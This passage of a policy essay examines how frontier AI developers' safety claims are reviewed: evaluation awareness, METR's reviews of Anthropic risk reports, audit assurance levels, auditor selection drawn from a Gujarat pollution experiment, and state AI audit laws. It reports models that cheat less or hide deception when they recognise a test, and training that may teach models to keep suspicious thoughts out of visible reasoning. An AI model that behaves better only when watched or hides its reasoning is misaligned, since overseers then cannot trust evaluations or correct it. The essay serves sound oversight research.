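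Developers have stated this limit with increasing precision. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo, after testing Claude Sonnet 4.5, couldn't rule out that the model's low rates of deception were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness". This tied the limit to a specific claim but didn't estimate the size of the effect. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 included figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The model correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions, according to *Evaluation Awareness* by IAPS, an AI policy think tank. A developer that counted only what the model wrote would therefore have missed nearly all of its test awareness.

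For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic also looked at the model's internal activity. A judge found that awareness of the test had shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavior audit, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation 96 percent of the time in AISI's own tests. The technical report behind that post, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), found that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

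These percentages show how common the problem is but not how much it changes the results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this criticism of the Mythos 5.2 card. Anthropic acknowledges that test awareness lowers its confidence, but gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect.

A hypothetical calculation shows why the size matters. Say a model misbehaves in 2 percent of all transcripts, and never in the 43 percent where awareness shaped a choice. Its rate in the rest is

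2 / 0.57 ≈ 3.5 percent,

which isn't very different. But if it never misbehaves in the 96 percent where it considers that it might be in a test, the rate in the remaining 4 percent is

2 / 0.04 = 50 percent.

The second figure is a worst case, because a model's reasoning about whether it is being tested doesn't always change its behavior. Still, a reader can't tell from the 2 percent frequency alone whether it is slightly or extremely misleading.

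Early measurements of the effect are mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong user took a task on which models tend to cheat and added one line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The author, who did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative.

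*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. That may help explain the result for Fable 5.2, since the added line revealed both that this was a benchmark and what it measured.

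The overall risk rating in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) only loosely reflects the report's stated limitation on evaluation awareness. The contents page lists "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe" among the limitations on page 68, and the overall assessment of misalignment risk on page 71. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its assessment and that its claims together would support a rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because of increased uncertainty. Mowshowitz also complains that the company sometimes concedes an objection and then leaves its conclusion unchanged.

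So uncertainty did move the rating by one step, but Anthropic's September system card attributed the change to recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests, and the summary doesn't mention test awareness as a cause. When the measured share then rose from 35 to 43 percent with Mythos 5.2, the rating stayed at "low", as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. That rating may well be right, and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with it, but a one-word rating is too coarse to show whether the higher figure affected the assessment.

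A developer could turn this into a usable limit by running the same scenarios with and without a notice that reveals the test and its purpose, then publishing both rates. It could add a lapse condition, such as a promise to review the rating if the gap exceeds a stated size. The comparison would be imperfect because a model may suspect a test even without the notice. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to have access to models' internals, so they can suppress the suspicion directly and see whether the behavior changes.

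## What does independent sign-off verify?

Independent sign-off verifies only the claims that a reviewer had enough access, time and freedom to check. The reviewer, a body the developer doesn't control, publishes a conclusion on whether those claims hold. Templates and limitations statements depend on developers to describe their own tests truthfully, so it helps if an outsider can compare those descriptions with the underlying records. But many external reviews cover only one model or one chapter of a report.

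### Four kinds of external review

Outsiders may test a model, assess the developer's written argument, check whether the developer followed its own framework, or audit the whole organization. People call all of these "external review", but each needs different access and supports a different conclusion.

| Kind of review | Access it needs | Conclusion it can support | What a reader may wrongly infer |
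|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | The version due for release, its visible reasoning, and a way to switch off safeguards | "With these tools and this much time, we did or didn't bring out the ability" | The model is safe |
| Assessing the written argument | The unredacted report, the evidence behind it, and staff who answer questions | "The evidence does or doesn't support the conclusion" | The reviewer repeated the tests |
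| Checking compliance with the framework | Every dated version of the framework, test records, release decisions, interviews | "The developer did what it had promised" | The promises were strict enough |
| Auditing the organization | All important models, including internal ones, plus security, computing records and decision-making | "The company manages these risks as it claims" | The conclusion will still hold next year |

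Tests can more easily show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities without writing harder tasks. Relying partly on past trends and some information from Anthropic, METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

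A review's label may not show what kind of review it was. For its "predeployment evaluation" of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and a staff interview, and supplemented this with its own tests over 10 business days. Three weeks later, METR (2026) had another 10 business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks. It said it wasn't verifying compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or assessing whether the model had particular alignment properties. A customer who learns only that METR evaluated Opus 5.5 before release could easily assume it had done both.

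The fictional cyber benchmark shows what each kind of review might catch. An outside tester could run the model on fresh tasks and find that it scores well above 54 percent. Someone assessing the written argument would notice that the confidence interval includes the alarm level, but couldn't spot grading errors without the transcripts. A compliance reviewer with dated versions of the framework would see that the developer raised the alarm level from 50 to 55 percent after seeing the score. But if the level had been 90 percent from the start, the developer could pass the compliance review with a very dangerous model. The annual audit in Illinois' new law is this kind of compliance review.

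An organizational audit is meant to prevent what Brundage and colleagues call "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about one part of a company but wrong about its overall risk. They give four examples:

- The auditor approves the public product, while staff use an internal model with wider permissions.
- The developer changes a filter or adds a tool after the audit.
- Each component is safe by itself, but the combination isn't.
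- The company secures its public service well but protects its model weights poorly.

### The EU Code before and after release

Appendix 3.5 of the EU Code, in the copy published by the Future of Life Institute, requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk before release, in addition to running their own tests. To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and adequate information security.

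A signatory must use external evaluators unless its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model, or it searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. In the second case, it must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exemption makes sense while qualified evaluators are scarce, because without it the shortage could block a harmless release. But a developer could also fail to find an evaluator because it offered too little time or access. The AI Office could question the search, but a reader of the public summary might not know that the developer had used the exemption.

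After a model's release, Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its visible reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Models that are similarly safe or safer are again exempt. Signatories may not retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for testing the model or publishing their findings, as long as the evaluators meet certain conditions, including following the company's published disclosure procedure. That procedure normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings. A longer delay is allowed only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

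Thirty business days is six weeks, twice the gap between METR's summaries for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, so a critical finding could appear after customers have moved to a newer model. Still, a fixed limit is much better for readers than an open-ended right to block publication.

Both provisions concern tests of a model. Neither requires an outsider to assess the developer's argument for accepting the risk or to check that the developer followed its framework. SB 53 doesn't require outside testing. It only requires large developers to describe their approach to using third parties and how much third parties were involved, so a statement like "an external organization contributed to our cyber evaluation" might be enough.

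### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit can justify. Several of the paper's authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which carry out such assessments.

| Level | Typical work | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months testing one system, with some internal information | Abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
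| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more, with internal records, interviews across teams, and safeguards removed for testing | Cherry-picked results; sloppy work; policies that staff don't follow in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to models and decisions and continuous monitoring | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Collusion; tampering with the monitoring itself |
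| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several independent teams, down to the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

An AAL-1 auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it. At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, so they could report, for example, that they had reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. But they still have to assume their samples are representative.

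That assumption matters a lot when violations are rare. Suppose a developer has made 200 decisions about releasing or using its models and broke its own rules in four of them. An auditor who examines 20 decisions at random will miss all four with probability

(180 × 179 × 178 × 177) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) ≈ 0.65.

Even an auditor who examines 100 of the decisions will miss all four about 6 percent of the time. If the company chooses the sample, these figures no longer apply.

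Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They roughly estimated the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two higher levels.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible because much of the technology and organization they require doesn't exist. To rule out a hidden training run, an auditor needs a reliable account of how the company used its computing power, which is technically hard to produce. AAL-4 would also require tamper-evident records and checks on the chips themselves. Engineers have tried secure environments that let a developer and an evaluator work without exposing their secrets to each other, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. The higher levels also require several accredited auditors,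 and Brundage and colleagues were still calling for an accreditation program. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

AAL-4 is for situations where neither side trusts the other. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on basic AI safety standards. A hospital choosing software probably doesn't need that much certainty, but it should know that an AAL-1 review isn't designed to catch a company that lies.

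### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports and publishes unusually full accounts of how it conducted the reviews. The first report it reviewed was a pilot on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic released the report together with an internal review and METR's external review (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*).

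| Published | Time since the review began | Non-public material | Anthropic's control over publication | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 10 weeks | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to a checklist, one staff interview | Review before publication; no changes made | Agreed that sabotage risk was very low |
| March 2026 | 4 weeks | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Veto; one passage reworded | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible |
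| May 2026 | 9 weeks | Internal review, survey questions, some internal monitoring results | Veto; no redactions | Agreed that the risk was very low, but found the evidence inadequate |
| November 2026 | A few months | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information | Agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models might have crossed a warning threshold |

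In the first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR exposed a weakness in the report's evidence by asking direct questions. It asked Anthropic to confirm a set of assumptions, including that training hadn't rewarded the model for keeping suspicious thoughts out of its written reasoning. Such training would make the reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model was doing. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible. After METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

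METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's answers to a similar, earlier checklist had made it more confident in its tests of GPT-5. But such answers are still a company's own claims, so METR asked to interview Anthropic employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. It managed only one interview, which turned up no substantial inconsistencies. It also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into the new model than into earlier ones.

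Over the ten weeks, the number of significant issues in METR's review fell from six to three, and the number of minor ones from 17 to nine. Some of the final issues were new. The published report is better than the version METR first received, but readers would have to read the review to know how much had changed.

A survey of 16 Anthropic employees shows how an error can get past a reviewer. Anthropic asked them whether Claude Opus 4.6 could, with modest improvements to its tools, replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

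In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) criticized that wording as somewhat overstated and raised the concern that the follow-up might have pressured staff. But it repeated the claim that all five had changed their answers, even though the reviewers had seen the unredacted report and asked many questions. By May, METR had learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

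METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found a bigger problem with the survey. The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50% chance". Someone who put the chance at 49 percent would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 1 percent, so even 16 negative answers couldn't show that the risk was very low.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, because of its own test results and because people had been using Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It added that it would probably have disagreed if it had needed to rely on Anthropic's evidence alone. The conclusion was probably right, but Anthropic's document gave readers too little reason to believe it, which a headline such as "METR agrees that risk is very low" would not show.

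METR (2026) published two versions of the May review and recommends the original, which covers the report as Anthropic first wrote it. In the updated version, METR assumes that Anthropic will correct the survey result, and so rates the presentation of the evidence as sufficient. Someone who read only the update might miss that the reviewers had found an error.

METR made clear that its May review also left out the sections on chemical and biological weapons. In August, Anthropic disclosed a failure in that area. According to The Next Web, filters meant to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons had been off for eleven months, until April 2026, on the platforms where contractors chat with the models. This failure was outside the scope of METR's review, so a reader who took METR's agreement to cover the whole document would have been wrong about one of the most serious risks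 in it.

### The private report and the public one

In November 2026 METR published a review of one section of Anthropic's August report, along with a much larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

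The public sentence may well have been accurate, but it made an uncertain estimate look like a clear result. METR's estimate of a related quantity, how much faster Anthropic's models were improving than before October 2025, was also about two, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. Data that uncertain can hardly show whether the true figure is above or below two. Only someone who had read both versions could have noticed the difference in tone.

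In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models available on July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement matters because such a threshold is supposed to trigger action before the risk becomes high.

Readers can't fully check METR's reasoning either. METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern, particularly for anyone worried about the pace of AI development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating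 Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), wanted fewer redactions but accepted them in return for having the study, and suggested that Congress obtain the full report.

This study looks closest to AAL-2 in duration and access, though it addressed one question rather than the whole company. METR used internal data on training, computing and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which also carries METR's name, covered another section of the same August report and drew only on the internal report.

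### When a reviewer's name reassures too much

A familiar name may give readers more confidence than the review justifies, much as some participants in the drug trials read too much into government approval.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared evaluators embedded in AI companies to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and isn't meaningfully independent, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

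METR's reviews are a useful check on Anthropic's documents, though a weak check on its decisions. Unlike a bank supervisor, METR has no legal powers and depends on agreements with the companies it reviews. It can't stop a release, and Anthropic could have vetoed several of its reviews. But METR's questions have led Anthropic to correct its reports, and METR's reviewers have publicly disagreed with the company.

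Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Accountants can verify accounts because there are settled rules for preparing them. AI developers don't make standardized claims about losing control of their models, and there is no agreed method for testing such claims. It is hard even to tell whether training has simply taught a model to do well on the tests. Cotra also argues that researchers can't develop better standards if they have to rely on private judgments.

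This seems right for the risk of losing control, but narrower claims are easier to verify. An outsider can check whether 81 of 150 answers were correct, whether a framework changed on March 3, or whether a survey respondent answered a question. "Verified" suits these claims, but "reviewed" would be more accurate for an overall judgment that risk is low.

### Publishing scope, access and dissent

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic promised a METR team employee-like access and named SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators. The company reasons that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so outsiders should see the evidence and publish their conclusions. More access should improve those conclusions, but readers still need to know what the evaluators saw and what they were free to publish.

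METR's control over publication has grown. Participants in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study across several companies, had no right to approve the industry-level text. METR called this an improvement on earlier arrangements, but warned that the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability. In the November work, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR also listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

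METR's earlier reviews also give each major claim separate ratings for the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and whether METR agrees. This practice is worth copying because it lets readers see that METR accepted a conclusion while finding significant issues in the argument for it.

A short statement in the system card could do the same for the fictional cyber benchmark:

> An independent security lab reviewed only this chapter. It had the unredacted text and all 150 transcripts for ten working days, but no access to the model. It confirmed the score of 54 percent but disagrees that this puts the model below our alarm level. One of its four reviewers thinks the model is probably above that level. We were allowed to remove confidential details from the review. We removed two, and neither affected its findings.

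Anthropic had the opportunity to edit METR's summary for the Opus 5.5 system card, although METR signed off on the final text. A simple rule would be that a developer may name a reviewer only next to a statement of scope that the reviewer wrote. The statement should also mention any access the developer refused. Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can.

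The statement should also report disagreement among the reviewers. Brinsa reports that "most" of the METR staff who worked on the November study judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Readers can tell from the word "most" that the evidence didn't settle the question even for people who had seen it.

Finally, the statement needs to give a date and say under what conditions the review lapses. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's findings to expire automatically when an important assumption stops being true. METR published its November review 16 weeks after the July 15 cutoff for the models covered, and by then METR had tested two newer models.

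## Who should choose and pay the independent reviewers?

The best evidence, which comes from factories in India, suggests that someone other than the developer should choose the reviewers, pay them and check their work. As of early December 2026, no US state had a law requiring all three for AI developers.

Developers usually decide which outsiders see their private information. Brundage and colleagues describe one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and say developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting reviews.

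### How shopping for a reviewer works

A reviewer who depends on a developer's fees has a reason to keep that developer happy. Even if the developer never asks for anything improper, it can hire someone else next year, and other reviewers will notice who gets the work.

Shopping can mislead readers even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose the developer of the fictional cyber benchmark wants an outside lab to endorse its claim that the model is below the alarm level. The evidence is weak, so each of five competent labs has only a 30 percent chance of endorsing it. If the developer must accept whichever lab a neutral body assigns, it gets its endorsement 30 percent of the time. If it can approach all five in private and name only a favorable one, the chance is

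1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83.

Shopping among labs is the same trick as running a test eight times and reporting the lowest score. The calculation assumes that the labs reach their views independently. Labs that see the same evidence will tend to agree, which makes shopping less effective.

Two features of the AI industry could increase the pressure on reviewers. There are few frontier developers, so a reviewer with three clients might lose a third of its income by offending one. Reviewers also need access to unreleased models and internal records, which only the developer can give, so even a reviewer that takes no money from developers could hesitate to publish a harsh finding.

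Brundage and colleagues want reviewers to disclose their financial relationships and to work under standard terms that prevent developers from shopping for a favorable reviewer. They also want waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The strongest direct evidence on changing who picks and pays auditors comes from a two-year randomized experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

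Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution and sent a report to the regulator. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. This was often less than the measurements cost to take, so some auditors were apparently not taking all of them.

The sample was all 473 plants in two regions that qualified for these audits. The researchers left 240 under the usual system and assigned 233 at random to a new one with four parts:

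1. The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, compared with the average of about 24,000 that plants in the other group reported paying.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20 percent of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the rechecks earned more.

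Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also rechecked a sample of plants audited under the usual system, so the researchers could compare how honest the auditors were in both groups. The first two rows of the table are for airborne particles, one of the pollutants measured. "Just under the limit" means between 75 and 100 percent of the limit.

| Measure | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
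| Particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to rechecks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from attracting more honest firms.

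Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group accounted for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

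### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Testing each part separately would have required groups with different combinations, and 473 plants were too few for that.

The parts probably also depend on one another. A central pool does little good if plants can still shop for a lenient auditor, and random assignment does little good if the fee doesn't cover honest measurement or nobody would notice a bribe. Duflo and colleagues found that reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But they introduced it for everyone in the new system at the same time, so something else could have caused the rise.

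Rules for auditors may not be enough. On paper, Gujarat's usual system already required auditors to renew their certification every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and allowed them to be struck off for inaccurate reports, but auditors still filed false reports. The rules might have worked better with real enforcement, because the regulator considered the audits so unreliable that its staff reviewed them mostly as a formality.

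Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to other sectors, and there are reasons for caution about applying them to AI. There is no agreed instrument for measuring the risk that a model will escape control, whereas two teams can measure the same chimney with the same equipment. The regulator also had a record of punishing polluters, and had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment. Honest audits might change behavior much less where a bad report has no consequences.

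AI reviewers may also be more trustworthy to begin with than Gujarat's auditors, many of whom were apparently inventing numbers. METR, for example, publishes its reasoning and has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. A neutral system for choosing reviewers would therefore have less outright fraud to prevent in AI, though it could still stop developers from shopping for lenient reviewers.

### Credit ratings and company accounts

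Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower often pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was larger when the borrower-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. They also cite a 2011 study by Griffin and Tang that compared two teams working on ratings of bundled debts at a single agency. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the difference between the two teams predicted later downgrades.

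Neither study was a randomized experiment, so other differences between the agencies or teams may explain some of the results. But the results are consistent with those from Gujarat, and they come from an industry where experts have to make judgments as well as take measurements, which makes them useful supplementary evidence for AI.

Companies in the United States still hire and pay their own auditors, even after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 reformed company audits. The act created a nonprofit overseer that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

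Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a nonprofit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would have final approval of the nonprofit's standards. This would deal with careless or dishonest reviewers, but if developers still chose among the accredited ones, they could keep looking for the most lenient.

### Audit duties in Illinois and New York

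Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to have a yearly outside audit, while New York's RAISE Act doesn't. In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

The law gives readers some ways to judge the auditor. According to a summary by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026), the report must name the people who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, explain their methods and describe any material departures from the law. The lead auditor must sign it. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency can see the report, and the developer must publish a high-level summary.

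The law also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Until AI auditing has more of these, a developer may be able to choose a convenient method as well as a convenient auditor.

### California's registry and voluntary verifiers

Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on September 9, 2026. One of them, SB 813, covers "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that assess AI systems. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes it as a voluntary framework that takes effect on January 1, 2027. California's Government Operations Agency will set requirements for these organizations' expertise, methods and independence from the companies they assess.

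An earlier version would have created a seven-member state commission to write two sets of standards, one for basic legal compliance and one for best practice. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to judge AI in medicine, finance, transportation and every other field. Amendments on August 24 removed the commission and its standards, according to BSA, a software industry association. The amendments also made clear that companies don't have to hire a verifier to develop or operate AI in California.

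The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. The agency must set up a public registry by January 1, 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may carry out "covered AI audits", according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). These audits assess the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A review of whether a model's overall risk is low, like METR's, might not count. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that the law also sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

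Registration could keep out unqualified auditors, but it resembles the certification that Gujarat already had. Neither California law requires frontier developers to be audited or stops them from choosing their own auditors. The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* could easily mislead readers about this. A developer that advertised a registered auditor could benefit from the same misunderstanding.

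### State-assigned evaluators in the ASSURE Act

The ASSURE Act (AB 1), a bill introduced in California on December 7, 2026, would go much further by having the state assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers. Legislators may change it as heavily as they changed SB 53 and SB 813.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's summary of her bill, AB 1, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), defines a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. SB 53 instead uses revenue of more than $500 million, so a company that spends heavily before it has many customers could escape the stricter parts of SB 53 but not those of AB 1. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reports that AB 1 would cover more companies than current law, as well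 as the development of models.

The bill would require developers to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally, not just before release. It would let the Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders, such as one requiring a developer to disclose information about a critical safety incident. It would also strengthen whistleblower protections.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan argues that the public knows about recent loss-of-control incidents at AI developers largely because the companies chose to report them. Evaluators on site could learn of such incidents without waiting for a company's report, and the company couldn't choose a more lenient team. But the summary doesn't specify who would pay the evaluators, whether they could publish their findings, or who would check their work. The results from Gujarat suggest that all three matter.

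### Federal and company proposals

The "Great American AI Act", a federal discussion draft from June 2026, would require large developers to hire a federally licensed verifier twice a year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would set rules on conflicts of interest, receive the results, and suspend or revoke licenses. It would publish only summaries that combine results from different audits, so readers might learn that some developers had failed but not which ones.

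Anthropic's own proposal, published the same month, would have developers regularly engage an independent evaluator with no financial interest in them, show it the unredacted risk report, and generally let it publish anything except confidential information. Government money or a shared fund could pay for the work. The evaluator would then not depend on a single client's fees, but a developer that still picked the evaluator could choose a sympathetic one.

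The table compares the arrangements. "Not stated" means that the official summaries of a law or bill don't settle the point.

| Arrangement | Who selects the reviewer | Who pays | Who sees the result | Who checks the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California, enacted) | Developer, if it wants a review | Presumably the developer | Not stated | State agency, through registration |
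| SB 315 (Illinois, enacted) | Developer | Developer | State officials; public gets a summary | Not stated |
| Great American AI Act (federal draft) | Developer, from a licensed list | Presumably the developer | Federal center; public gets combined findings | Federal center, through licensing |
| Anthropic's proposal | Developer | Possibly government or a shared fund | Public, minus confidential details | Possibly a licensing body |
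| ASSURE Act (California, introduced) | State | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Gujarat's new system | Researchers, at random | Central pool | Regulator and plant | Independent engineers, who recheck 20% of readings |

### Who supported the 2026 laws

OpenAI supported both California laws and called on Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements, according to Xinhua. OpenAI and Anthropic also supported the Illinois law. The philanthropic Omidyar Network and the Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body, backed SB 813 while it still included the standards commission.

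A developer gives up little by supporting a voluntary framework. Support for the Illinois law is stronger evidence that these companies accept outside scrutiny, because the law requires them to pay for an audit every year. But the law also lets them choose the auditor, so their support doesn't show that they would accept one chosen by the state.

### The case against state-assigned reviewers

A shortage of qualified reviewers is probably the most serious practical problem. In opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked comprehensive standards and enough resources for complex audits. Gujarat, by contrast, had between 34 and 42 audit firms to draw from each year. If only four organizations can test a frontier model for biological risks and two have conflicts of interest, a random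 draw has only two to choose from. A state that rushes might assign reviewers who can't recognize a weak test, and their approval would give readers unwarranted reassurance.

The shortage of reviewers is a better argument for starting with a few developers and the most serious risks than for letting developers choose their reviewers, because they would be choosing from the same small group. The Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote also says California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

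Security is a harder objection to answer. An evaluator inside a developer might see unreleased models, details of bioweapons tests or methods that a rival would pay for. Each extra person with access could leak this information, and the developer may have less say over whom the state sends. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to a few members of the audit team, on site and under strict confidentiality agreements. They point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and with the specialists they hire to break into their networks. Companies usually hire those outsiders themselves, though, so developers could reasonably ask for a right to object to a state-appointed evaluator on security grounds.

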